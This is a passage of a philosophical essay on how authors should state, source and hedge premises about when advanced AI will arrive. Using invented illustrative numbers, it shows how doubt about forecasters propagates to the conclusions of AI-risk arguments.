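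In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann's argument that ethical concern is a scarce resource that we shouldn't waste on remote possibilities. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would have no ethical guidance as they developed new technologies, and some of the most important work in ethics would stop. She thought people should put their effort where it does the most good, even if the problem isn't current or likely. If an outcome would be bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for it even when it is very improbable.

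Roache gives a good reason to study unlikely events, but her reply doesn't show that a bare conditional is enough. Her comparison of costs and benefits has to weight the harm by its probability, which an "if" doesn't supply. Nordmann could accept her whole method and still object to an author who drops the "if" without saying how likely the technology is.

### A chance of at least 1%

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* gives a probability, but a very low one. The post claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. It adds the principle that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade we will develop technology we can't be confident of surviving, the risk warrants urgent research and precautions. The post separates the probability from the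 principle to make philosophers who dismiss AI risk say whether they think the chance is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't.

The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the chance of a catastrophe would be lower. The conclusion is correspondingly modest and leaves open what form the precautions should take.

An author who claims "at least 1%" must show that every lower figure is unreasonable, and some skilled forecasters may have held lower figures. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI had arrived by 2030, so they would presumably have given superintelligence a lower chance. Their poor record on AI makes this weaker evidence against the post, but the author can't assume everyone accepts the claim.

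One commenter on the post would have started with a probability well below 1% for any single decade, and thought current methods were irrelevant to superintelligence. The commenter compared today's excitement with that of 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine could do. Another century passed before engineers built the first general-purpose electronic computer. The author replied that people in 1843 should still have thought rapid progress was more likely in their own time than in most decades, while being about 99% sure that they would soon meet an obstacle. The long delay is consistent with a 1% chance of early success.

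For the same reason, experience can hardly ever count against such a claim. Another commenter called it unfalsifiable, and noted that someone who gives AGI a 2% chance within a decade and someone who gives it one in 50,000 could both feel vindicated if it doesn't arrive. "Unfalsifiable" is a little too strong, because a decade without AGI would favour the lower figure by 1.02 to 1, while its arrival would favour the higher one by 1,000 to 1. But unless AGI arrives, readers will learn almost nothing about which figure was right, so they have to judge the author's reasons in advance.

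The principle's threshold is also debatable. A third participant supposed that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the next hundred years. Spread evenly, this is 2.5% per decade, which the participant divided by five to get a cautious estimate for the next decade. The result, 0.5%, is below the post's threshold, but the participant still thought it worth worrying about. Others might want a higher threshold, or might first ask whether anything useful can be done. The commenter who doubted the 1% also argued that AI risk already gets plenty of attention, and that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

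### Can hedging keep values out of the premise?

Choosing a threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether scientists can leave such judgements to other people. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that they can't, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how much evidence is enough should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, she should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

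Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. For example, one reader of an AI forecast may be choosing a research topic while another is deciding whether to ban a technology. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, so she must still decide when she has enough evidence for that hypothesis.

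Gregor Betz has defended Jeffrey's side by pointing out that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range instead of a number, or make the claim conditional on an assumption they can't establish. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidance, as he reads it, is to give only an order of magnitude when experts can't agree on a range. If he is right, a philosopher could avoid value judgements by sufficiently weakening her premise about when advanced AI will arrive.

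William James observed that believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims. Hedging helps us avoid errors, but it also leaves us with fewer true beliefs. Almost nobody would deny that advanced AI might arrive before 2100, but a government learns very little from that. How far a philosopher should weaken her premise depends on what her readers need to know and on whether alarming them needlessly would be worse than reassuring them wrongly.

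Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers can't avoid value judgements even if they don't have to declare a hypothesis true or false. For example, the climate panel's scale uses "unlikely" for probabilities below a third and "about as likely as not" for the next third. Suppose an adviser using this scale thinks the probability of advanced AI by 2040 is between 0.25 and 0.4. Both phrases fit part of her range, and if she has to pick one, she may have to consider which would mislead her audience more dangerously.

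*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes the middle position that scientists can achieve Jeffrey's ideal when their choice of method adds little uncertainty and when people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report. Timeline forecasts do badly on both counts. A philosopher who fears complacency may prefer the survey's earlier date, 2047, while one who fears panic may prefer the later date, 2116. A philosopher can reduce the influence of her values by giving both dates and explaining which milestone her argument needs. She can also state the probability separately from the threshold for action, as the forum post does, so that a reader can reject one without rejecting the other.

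### Publishing a premise one does not believe

Bales guesses in a footnote that AI won't insatiably seek power, because he is sceptical of parts of the argument that it will and expects people to act to reduce the risk. He published the paper anyway because he thinks studying the possibility can make us surer about the risks and help us reduce them. This is consistent with his guess, which depends partly on people taking the possibility seriously enough to act.

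Alexandra Plakias goes further in her 2019 paper "Publishing Without Belief". She argues that philosophers may publish claims they don't believe, and need not say so, since the author's beliefs don't make the argument better or worse. Will Fleisher agrees about new theories, which philosophers often advocate to start a debate, but he thinks they should believe any claim they offer as evidence for others to build on. Işık Sarıhan objects that an author's doubts usually have a cause, such as a weakness in the evidence, so an author who hides her doubts may be hiding something readers need to assess the argument.

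An author who includes a premise about when advanced AI will arrive is normally making a claim for others to build on. Few readers can check it, so they rely on her word or her sources. If she writes that advanced AI will arrive by 2040 but privately gives this a 10% chance, later writers may count her as one more informed person who expects it by then. Even Plakias's point about arguments gives little support to hiding her doubt, because readers who take the date on trust treat her opinion as evidence.

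An author can defend a conditional premise without believing its "if" clause. She can write about what would follow if advanced AI arrived by 2040 while expecting it in 2080. She should still say so, as Bales does about power-seeking, because readers may assume she chose 2040 for a reason.

### Naming the source and the credence

Clarke recommends that people who take a date from others say whom they are deferring to and how. One reason is the danger of counting one opinion many times. Another is that deference is confusing, and people who never explain how they do it never have to check whether their method makes sense. He also advises anyone who asks for a person's timeline to ask how that person arrived at it.

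In one of his sample sentences, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. This is honest, but a philosopher should also say which part of Cotra's work they are deferring to. For example, one commenter on Clarke's post relied on Cotra's method but not her date, defending her model as the best publicly available by many measures while saying that its estimates of the compute needed were orders of magnitude too high.

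Consider how a philosopher might apply this advice to a vague premise: "Many experts believe that advanced AI could arrive within the next few decades." The experts could be AI researchers or superforecasters. "Advanced AI" could mean a system that writes software or one that does every job. "Could" is compatible with a probability of 1% and with one of 90%, and the author hasn't said whether she agrees. She might write this instead:

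> My credence is 0.4 that by the end of 2050 AI will be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. I have no independent estimate, so I take the figure from the experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. Their median answers were an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happens.

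This premise is longer, but everything after its first sentence could go in a footnote. Readers can check how the author reached 0.4 and whether the milestone is the one her next premise needs. They can also see that the panel was predicting agreement that such AI exists, which may come later than the AI. If the author raises her credence for this reason, she should say by how much.

She can keep the conditional wording if she prefers it. Many philosophers have good reason to, since they know most about the link between advanced AI and its dangers. She would write that if AI of this kind exists by 2050, certain dangers follow. In the next sentence, she would give her credence that such AI will exist by then. A reader who thinks 0.4 is much too high can replace it and keep the rest of the argument. When the institute publishes a new survey, anyone can see which number to update.

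## How far does doubt about the forecasters weaken the conclusion?

A reader who becomes more or less confident in a philosopher's premise about when advanced AI will arrive may also have to change her confidence in the conclusion. To work out by how much, she needs a way to turn doubt about the forecasters into a new probability for that premise, and a way to combine it with the other premises. Nobody has measured most of the probabilities involved, so the examples use invented numbers to show how the calculation works. They are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

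### From premises to conclusion

If the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true too. Someone who is unsure of the premises can still work out how unsure she may be of the conclusion. Let the uncertainty of a claim be 1 minus its probability, so that a claim with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. Adams's theorem, which bears the name of the logician Ernest Adams, says that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion C is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises P₁ to Pₙ:

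u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof of the theorem, in 1966. Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) explains it with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lying lengthwise in a box of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap for the probability that both are true. The conclusion is true whenever both premises are, so its probability is at least 0.7. The same step works for a third premise if the first two are treated as one.

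Dung's argument has five premises. If a reader gives each one a probability of 0.9, the uncertainties of 0.1 add up to 0.5, so his conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. If she lowers the first premise, about the date, to 0.6, the uncertainties add up to 0.8 and the conclusion's minimum probability falls to 0.2.

This guarantee is low because the theorem assumes nothing about how the premises are related. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state that if an argument needs all its premises, its conclusion can be as uncertain as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If that sum is 1 or more, as it is for ten premises with a probability of 0.9 each, the conclusion can have a probability of zero. In Edgington's example, each of a million lottery tickets will almost certainly lose, but the conclusion that they will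 all lose is almost certainly false.

Carlsmith instead multiplies the probability of his first premise by the probability of each later step, given the earlier ones. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the product is 0.59, and lowering the first to 0.6 reduces it to 0.39.

The two methods give different answers because they treat "if" differently. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so a reader who gives it a probability of 0.9 is allowing a 0.1 chance that A happens without B. If she instead means that B has a probability of 0.9 given A, and A has a probability of 0.6, the chance of A without B is only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. On this reading, the uncertainties of the five premises are 0.4, 0.06, 0.054, 0.049 and 0.044. They add up to 0.61, so Adams's theorem gives 0.39, the same as multiplication.

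Most readers who give 0.9 to "if humanity can build such AI, someone will build it" probably imagine that humanity can and then ask how likely it is that someone will. If they do, 0.39 is probably closer to what they think than 0.2. Someone who instead judges each step separately and then multiplies is assuming that the steps are independent. Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively deductive" when it looks like pure logic but needs an assumption of independence to make its conclusion probable.

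Both 0.2 and 0.39 are minimums, because a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, Dung's third premise is that some of the AI will be misaligned. Even if that is false, a group might use obedient AI to build a weapon that kills everyone.

An author can also rely less on a doubtful premise by adding a second route to the same conclusion. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer being correct, while the conclusion that at least 600 are can survive some mistakes. Similarly, a philosopher might argue that advanced AI will arrive by 2100 either through scaling or through some new breakthrough. If each route has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the probability of arrival is 0.84. If they are not independent, it could be as low as 0.6,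 because the same event, such as a war that stops all research, could block both. The second route therefore strengthens her argument only if she can show that it might succeed where the first fails.

### Putting a number on trust

Suppose the philosopher gets her probability of arrival from a group of forecasters. She thinks there is a probability r that they are reliable, which means that theirs is the figure she should adopt. If they aren't, she has to use her fallback credence, the probability she would give to arrival if their opinions carried no information. Her credence should then be

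r × forecast + (1 − r) × fallback credence

Doubt about the forecasters moves her towards her fallback credence, which may be higher or lower than their forecast. If r is 0.6, the forecast is 0.5 and her fallback is 0.2, her credence is 0.38 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2), which is lower than the forecast. If r is still 0.6 but the forecast is 0.1 and her fallback is 0.4, her credence is 0.22, more than twice the forecast.

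The table uses invented numbers to follow both examples through to the conclusion. She gives each of the four other premises a credence of 0.9, assuming the ones before it are true, so her credence in the conclusion is 0.66 times her credence in arrival.

| Forecast | Fallback credence | Trust (r) | Credence in arrival | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
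| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

In the first example, a 40% chance that the forecasters are worthless lowers the probability of the conclusion by about a quarter. Lowering each of the other four premises from 0.9 to 0.84 would do the same. If a critic persuades her that the forecasters know nothing at all, the probability is still 0.13. To lower it further, he has to argue for a lower fallback credence or attack another premise.

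In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the same formula to scientific estimates of very small risks, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They think the chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. One analysis they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

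Ord and colleagues say that this correction matters mostly when the estimate is very low, since the same doubt might only change 10% to 10.001%. This is right if the argument is almost certainly sound. But nobody should be 99.9% sure that a forecast of advanced AI is reliable, and with trust at 0.6 the correction is large even for a forecast of 0.5. They also answer the objection that extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. They agree that it could in general, and that it lowers very high estimates, but it raises the ones they discuss because almost any fallback credence is higher than one in a billion. If a philosopher cites their paper to show that doubt about AI forecasts makes catastrophe more likely, she has to show that her fallback credence is above the forecast.

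Their paper also suggests a way to estimate r. An argument can go wrong in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. For Cotra's forecast, the theory might be that enough compute produces transformative AI, and the model would include her estimates of how much is enough. If a philosopher gives the theory 0.7, the model 0.8 if the theory is right, and the calculations 0.95, then r is 0.53. The 0.95 may be too high. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results. Many of these errors were slips in rounding or copying, though, and a few of those could leave a forecast of this kind largely unchanged.

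On one view, a theory or model only needs to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is false but adequate for predicting the path of an asteroid. A forecasting model can likewise be adequate for a premise about 2100 but not for one about 2047, so a philosopher shouldn't trust a forecaster equally for every date.

A second argument can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 0.4 chance of being flawed, there is only a 0.16 chance that both are. But two forecasting models that rely on the same assumption about growth in compute can both fail if that assumption is wrong, so the philosopher can't just multiply their chances of failure.

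### Where does the fallback credence come from?

The less she trusts the forecasters, the more the result depends on her fallback credence, which she also needs a reason for. If r is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.5, her credence in arrival could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the fallback.

She might start from how long researchers have tried without success. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every possible yearly chance of success is initially equally likely. After n years of failure, the probability of success within the next k years is then k ÷ (n + k + 1). If she counts from 1956, n is about 70, and the probability of arrival by 2050 (k = 24) is 0.25. If she counts from 1843, when Lovelace wrote about Babbage's machine, it is 0.12. The rule also doesn't account for what researchers achieved in those years, and anyone who has watched AI systems improve has a reason to choose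 a higher probability.

She can use benchmark scores or other evidence about AI to set her fallback, as long as she leaves out the forecasters' opinions. That may be difficult, because a vague feeling that advanced AI is coming soon, or that it is all hype, may come from those same forecasters. She would then be counting their opinions twice, once in the forecast and again in the fallback.

A sceptic who dismisses the forecasts and gives advanced AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2050 has to defend that figure in the same way.

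### When the forecast is a surprise

If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you will probably trust him less than before. Similarly, a philosopher who thinks advanced AI is very unlikely by a certain date may lose some trust in a forecaster who predicts it. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann give a formula for such cases that was written for scientific instruments but also works for people.

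They assume that a source is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and that the listener doesn't know which. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one says yes with some fixed probability a, whatever the truth is. Let h be the listener's credence in arrival before hearing anything, and r her trust in the source at that point. A reliable source will say yes only if advanced AI is going to arrive, which has a probability of hr. An unreliable one will say yes with a probability of a(1 − r). The total probability of hearing yes is therefore

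hr + a(1 − r)

The probability of hearing yes when it is also true is hr + ha(1 − r), because an unreliable source can be right by luck. Dividing this by the total gives her new credence in arrival:

h(r + a(1 − r)) ÷ (hr + a(1 − r))

Her new trust in the source is hr divided by the same total.

Suppose h is 0.1, r is 0.6 and a is 0.5. In 100 such cases, the source is reliable in 60 and says yes in 6 of those. It is unreliable in the other 40, where it says yes 20 times and is right by chance in 2. So she hears yes 26 times. The answer is true in 8 of these cases and comes from a reliable source in 6. After hearing yes, her credence in arrival should rise from 0.1 to 0.31, and her trust should fall from 0.6 to 0.23.

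So r in the earlier calculation has to be her trust after she has heard the forecast. If she treats "yes" as a forecast of 1 and keeps her trust at 0.6, she gets 0.64 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1), which is about twice as high as it should be. With her reduced trust of 0.23, she gets the correct figure of 0.31.

How far her trust falls also depends on how often an unreliable forecaster would predict early arrival. If he would do so 90% of the time, perhaps because he works for a company that benefits from such predictions, her trust drops to 0.14 and her credence rises only to 0.23. If he would do so just 10% of the time, his prediction doesn't reduce her trust at all, and her credence rises to 0.64. Her trust falls only when her initial credence in early arrival (h) is lower than the probability that an unreliable forecaster would predict it (a).

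The formula can also make people trust whoever agrees with them. If the source had said no in the original example, her trust would have risen from 0.6 to 0.73. A second philosopher, who began with a credence of 0.9 in arrival, would trust the same source more after a yes and less after a no, though neither philosopher would have checked any predictions. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two options for people without direct contact with a source. They can assume that it is moderately reliable or judge it by how plausible its claims seem. The second option makes sense only if the listener's starting credence was reasonable.

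People do seem to judge claims by their sources and sources by their claims. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave volunteers claims such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and told them that the speaker was a nurse or a drug addict. The volunteers believed a claim more when it came from a reliable speaker, and trusted a speaker less after an unexpected claim. Collins and colleagues also describe a rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be wrong so often that its claims count as evidence for the opposite. A buyer who distrusts a used-car dealer, for example, may take his praise of one car as a reason to buy another. In computer simulations using this model, groups typically split into opposed camps. A philosopher should therefore be slow to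 treat an AI company's early date as evidence for a late one. This inference requires the company to be wrong more often than chance, and a company that always predicts early arrival is merely uninformative.

A second report helps more if it comes from an independent source. In the original example, a second yes from the same source raises the philosopher's credence from 0.31 to 0.44, while a yes from a new source, trusted as much as the first was at the start, raises it to 0.64. Bovens and Hartmann found that the opposite can also be true. If she has little trust in either source, and unreliable sources seldom say yes, two yeses from one source are better evidence than one yes from each of two sources, because a source that answers at random would be unlikely to say yes twice.

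That result depends on unreliable sources answering at random each time. Claveau (2013) objects in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that an unreliable source may instead be systematically biased, and shows that varied evidence then regains its advantage. Bias fits unreliable AI forecasters better than randomness does. An enthusiast who predicts early arrival in one survey will predict it in the next, whatever the truth is, so his consistency is not evidence that he knows when advanced AI will arrive.

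Bovens and Hartmann also found that further supporting reports from one source can lower the listener's credence in a hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster reports one sign of approaching AI, and then another. The philosopher starts with a credence of 0.5 that advanced AI is near. She gives the forecaster a 0.3 chance of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable forecaster would report any given sign 90% of the time. Each sign has a 0.3 chance of appearing if advanced AI is near and a 0.05 chance if it isn't. His first report raises her credence to 0.53, but his second lowers it to 0.51, because she now suspects that he reports signs whether or not they have appeared.

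A more basic limitation for this subject is that the model handles only yes-or-no forecasts, while forecasters usually give probabilities. The model can be extended to include these. Suppose the philosopher's credence is 0.1, her trust is 0.6 and the forecaster says 0.5. She thinks a reliable forecaster would have had a 10% chance of giving that figure, and an unreliable one a 40% chance. Her trust should fall to 0.27, and her credence should rise to 0.21 rather than the 0.34 she would have reached with her original trust. But she needs to know how often reliable and unreliable forecasters give each figure, and nobody has a record of forecasts about advanced AI from which to work that out.

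### Premises from the same community

A philosopher might rely on researchers who worry about AI risk for both her estimate of when advanced AI will arrive and her view of how hard it will be to control. Suppose each premise has a probability of 0.8 if this community is reliable and 0.2 if it isn't, and she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Each premise then has a probability of 0.5. If the premises are otherwise independent, the probability that both are true is 0.34, not the 0.25 she would get by multiplying 0.5 by 0.5, because both depend on whether the same community is reliable.

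This counts her doubt about the community twice. If the community is reliable, the probability that both premises are true is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If it is unreliable, the probability is 0.04. The average is 0.34. She would get the same answer by multiplying as Carlsmith does, with each step conditional on the earlier ones. If the first premise is true, the community is more likely to be reliable, so the probability of the second premise rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and 0.5 × 0.68 is 0.34.

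Discounting each premise separately because of the same distrust of the forecasters is a mistake that grows with the number of premises. If all five premises came from this community, their joint probability would be 0.16, but multiplying five separate figures of 0.5 would give 0.03. A critic who did this would make the argument look about five times weaker than his own doubt justifies.

Sharing a source has the opposite effect when the argument needs only one of the two premises to be true. The probability that at least one is true is 0.66 with a shared source and 0.75 with independent ones. A philosopher who offers two routes to her conclusion therefore gains less from the second if both rely on the same source.

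The community may also be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Someone could understand why AI systems are hard to control without having any idea when they will become powerful. If the community's reliability on one subject is no evidence of its reliability on the other, 0.25 is correct after all. If it is some evidence, the answer is between 0.25 and 0.34.

A shared error can also push two premises in opposite directions. Suppose the community is either right about technology or too optimistic about it. If it is right, advanced AI will probably arrive by the date (0.8), and researchers will probably learn to control it, so the premise that they won't has a probability of 0.2. If it is too optimistic, the two probabilities are swapped. If the two cases are equally likely, each premise still has a probability of 0.5, but the probability that both are true is 0.16, compared with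 0.25 if they were independent. So the philosopher has to ask how a shared source is likely to be wrong before she adjusts for it.

### When the danger depends on the date

All these calculations treat arrival by a certain date as a single event, but advanced AI may be more dangerous if it arrives early. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that it arrives by 2040 and a 0.4 chance that it arrives between then and 2100. Suppose also that the chance it causes a catastrophe is 0.2 if it arrives early and 0.05 if it arrives late. The total risk of catastrophe is then 0.08 (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05).

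Now suppose the philosopher loses some trust in the forecasters who expect early arrival, and moves 0.1 of probability from the early period to the late one. Her premise that AI will arrive by 2100 still has a probability of 0.7, but the risk of catastrophe has fallen to 0.065. If she had written "if advanced AI arrives by 2100, there is an 11% chance of catastrophe", she would have missed this change, because the 11% was correct before the shift but is now too high.

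A late date in the premise therefore protects the premise from disagreement among forecasters, but it doesn't protect the conclusion. A philosopher can avoid this problem by dividing the century into periods and assigning a separate risk to each. But she then needs a forecast for every period, and more of her figures will depend on people whose judgment she can't check.

### One number or a range?

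A philosopher who reports a final figure of 0.25 may seem to know more than she does. She had no exact value for her trust in the forecasters, and her fallback credence depended on where she started counting. Ord and colleagues face a similar problem in their diagram of a report's estimate, where they use grey shading for the part where the argument fails because the amount of risk there is unknown. Reporting a range of probabilities shows some of this uncertainty.

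The logic itself can also produce a range, even when the premises have exact probabilities. If advanced AI has a 0.6 probability of arriving, and catastrophe has a 0.9 probability if it does, then the overall probability of catastrophe is between 0.54 and 0.94, because the premises don't include the probability of catastrophe if advanced AI never arrives. *Degradation in Probability Logic* reports that arguments with two premises usually turn exact probabilities into a range, and that adding premises widens it.

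Suppose the forecast is again 0.5, and the philosopher's trust could reasonably range from 0.4 to 0.8, her fallback credence from 0.1 to 0.4, and the probability of each of the other four premises from 0.8 to 0.95. The table shows how much each kind of doubt matters.

| What varies | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nothing (trust 0.6, fallback 0.2, other premises 0.9) | 0.25 |
| Trust and fallback credence | 0.17 to 0.31 |
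| The other four premises | 0.16 to 0.31 |
| All of them | 0.11 to 0.39 |

With these numbers, substantial doubt about the forecasters weakens the conclusion about as much as modest doubt about the four premises that don't depend on them. A critic who questions only the date may therefore overlook half the uncertainty.

Edgington defends exact numbers as a useful idealisation. She concedes that people's degrees of belief are seldom precise, but says that numbers let us add and multiply them, and so see how one belief limits another. Her condition is that no interesting result should depend on small differences between the numbers. That is a reason to calculate with single figures and then vary them, as in the table.

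Defenders of single numbers can add that the ends of a range are no easier to justify than its middle. If the philosopher can't justify a fallback of 0.2 over 0.25, she can't justify a lower limit of 0.1 over 0.08 either. The widest range also exaggerates her doubt, since the conclusion falls to 0.11 only if every input takes its least favorable value at once. And a range may not settle what she should do. If precautions are worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.2, a range from 0.11 to 0.39 includes values on both sides of that threshold, so she still has to decide which part of the range to take most seriously.

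For other decisions, the range is enough. Someone who would take precautions against a 5% risk can take them without settling how far to trust the forecasters, because even the lowest figure is more than twice that. These premises also don't support the claim that catastrophe is more likely than not, since the highest figure is below 50%.
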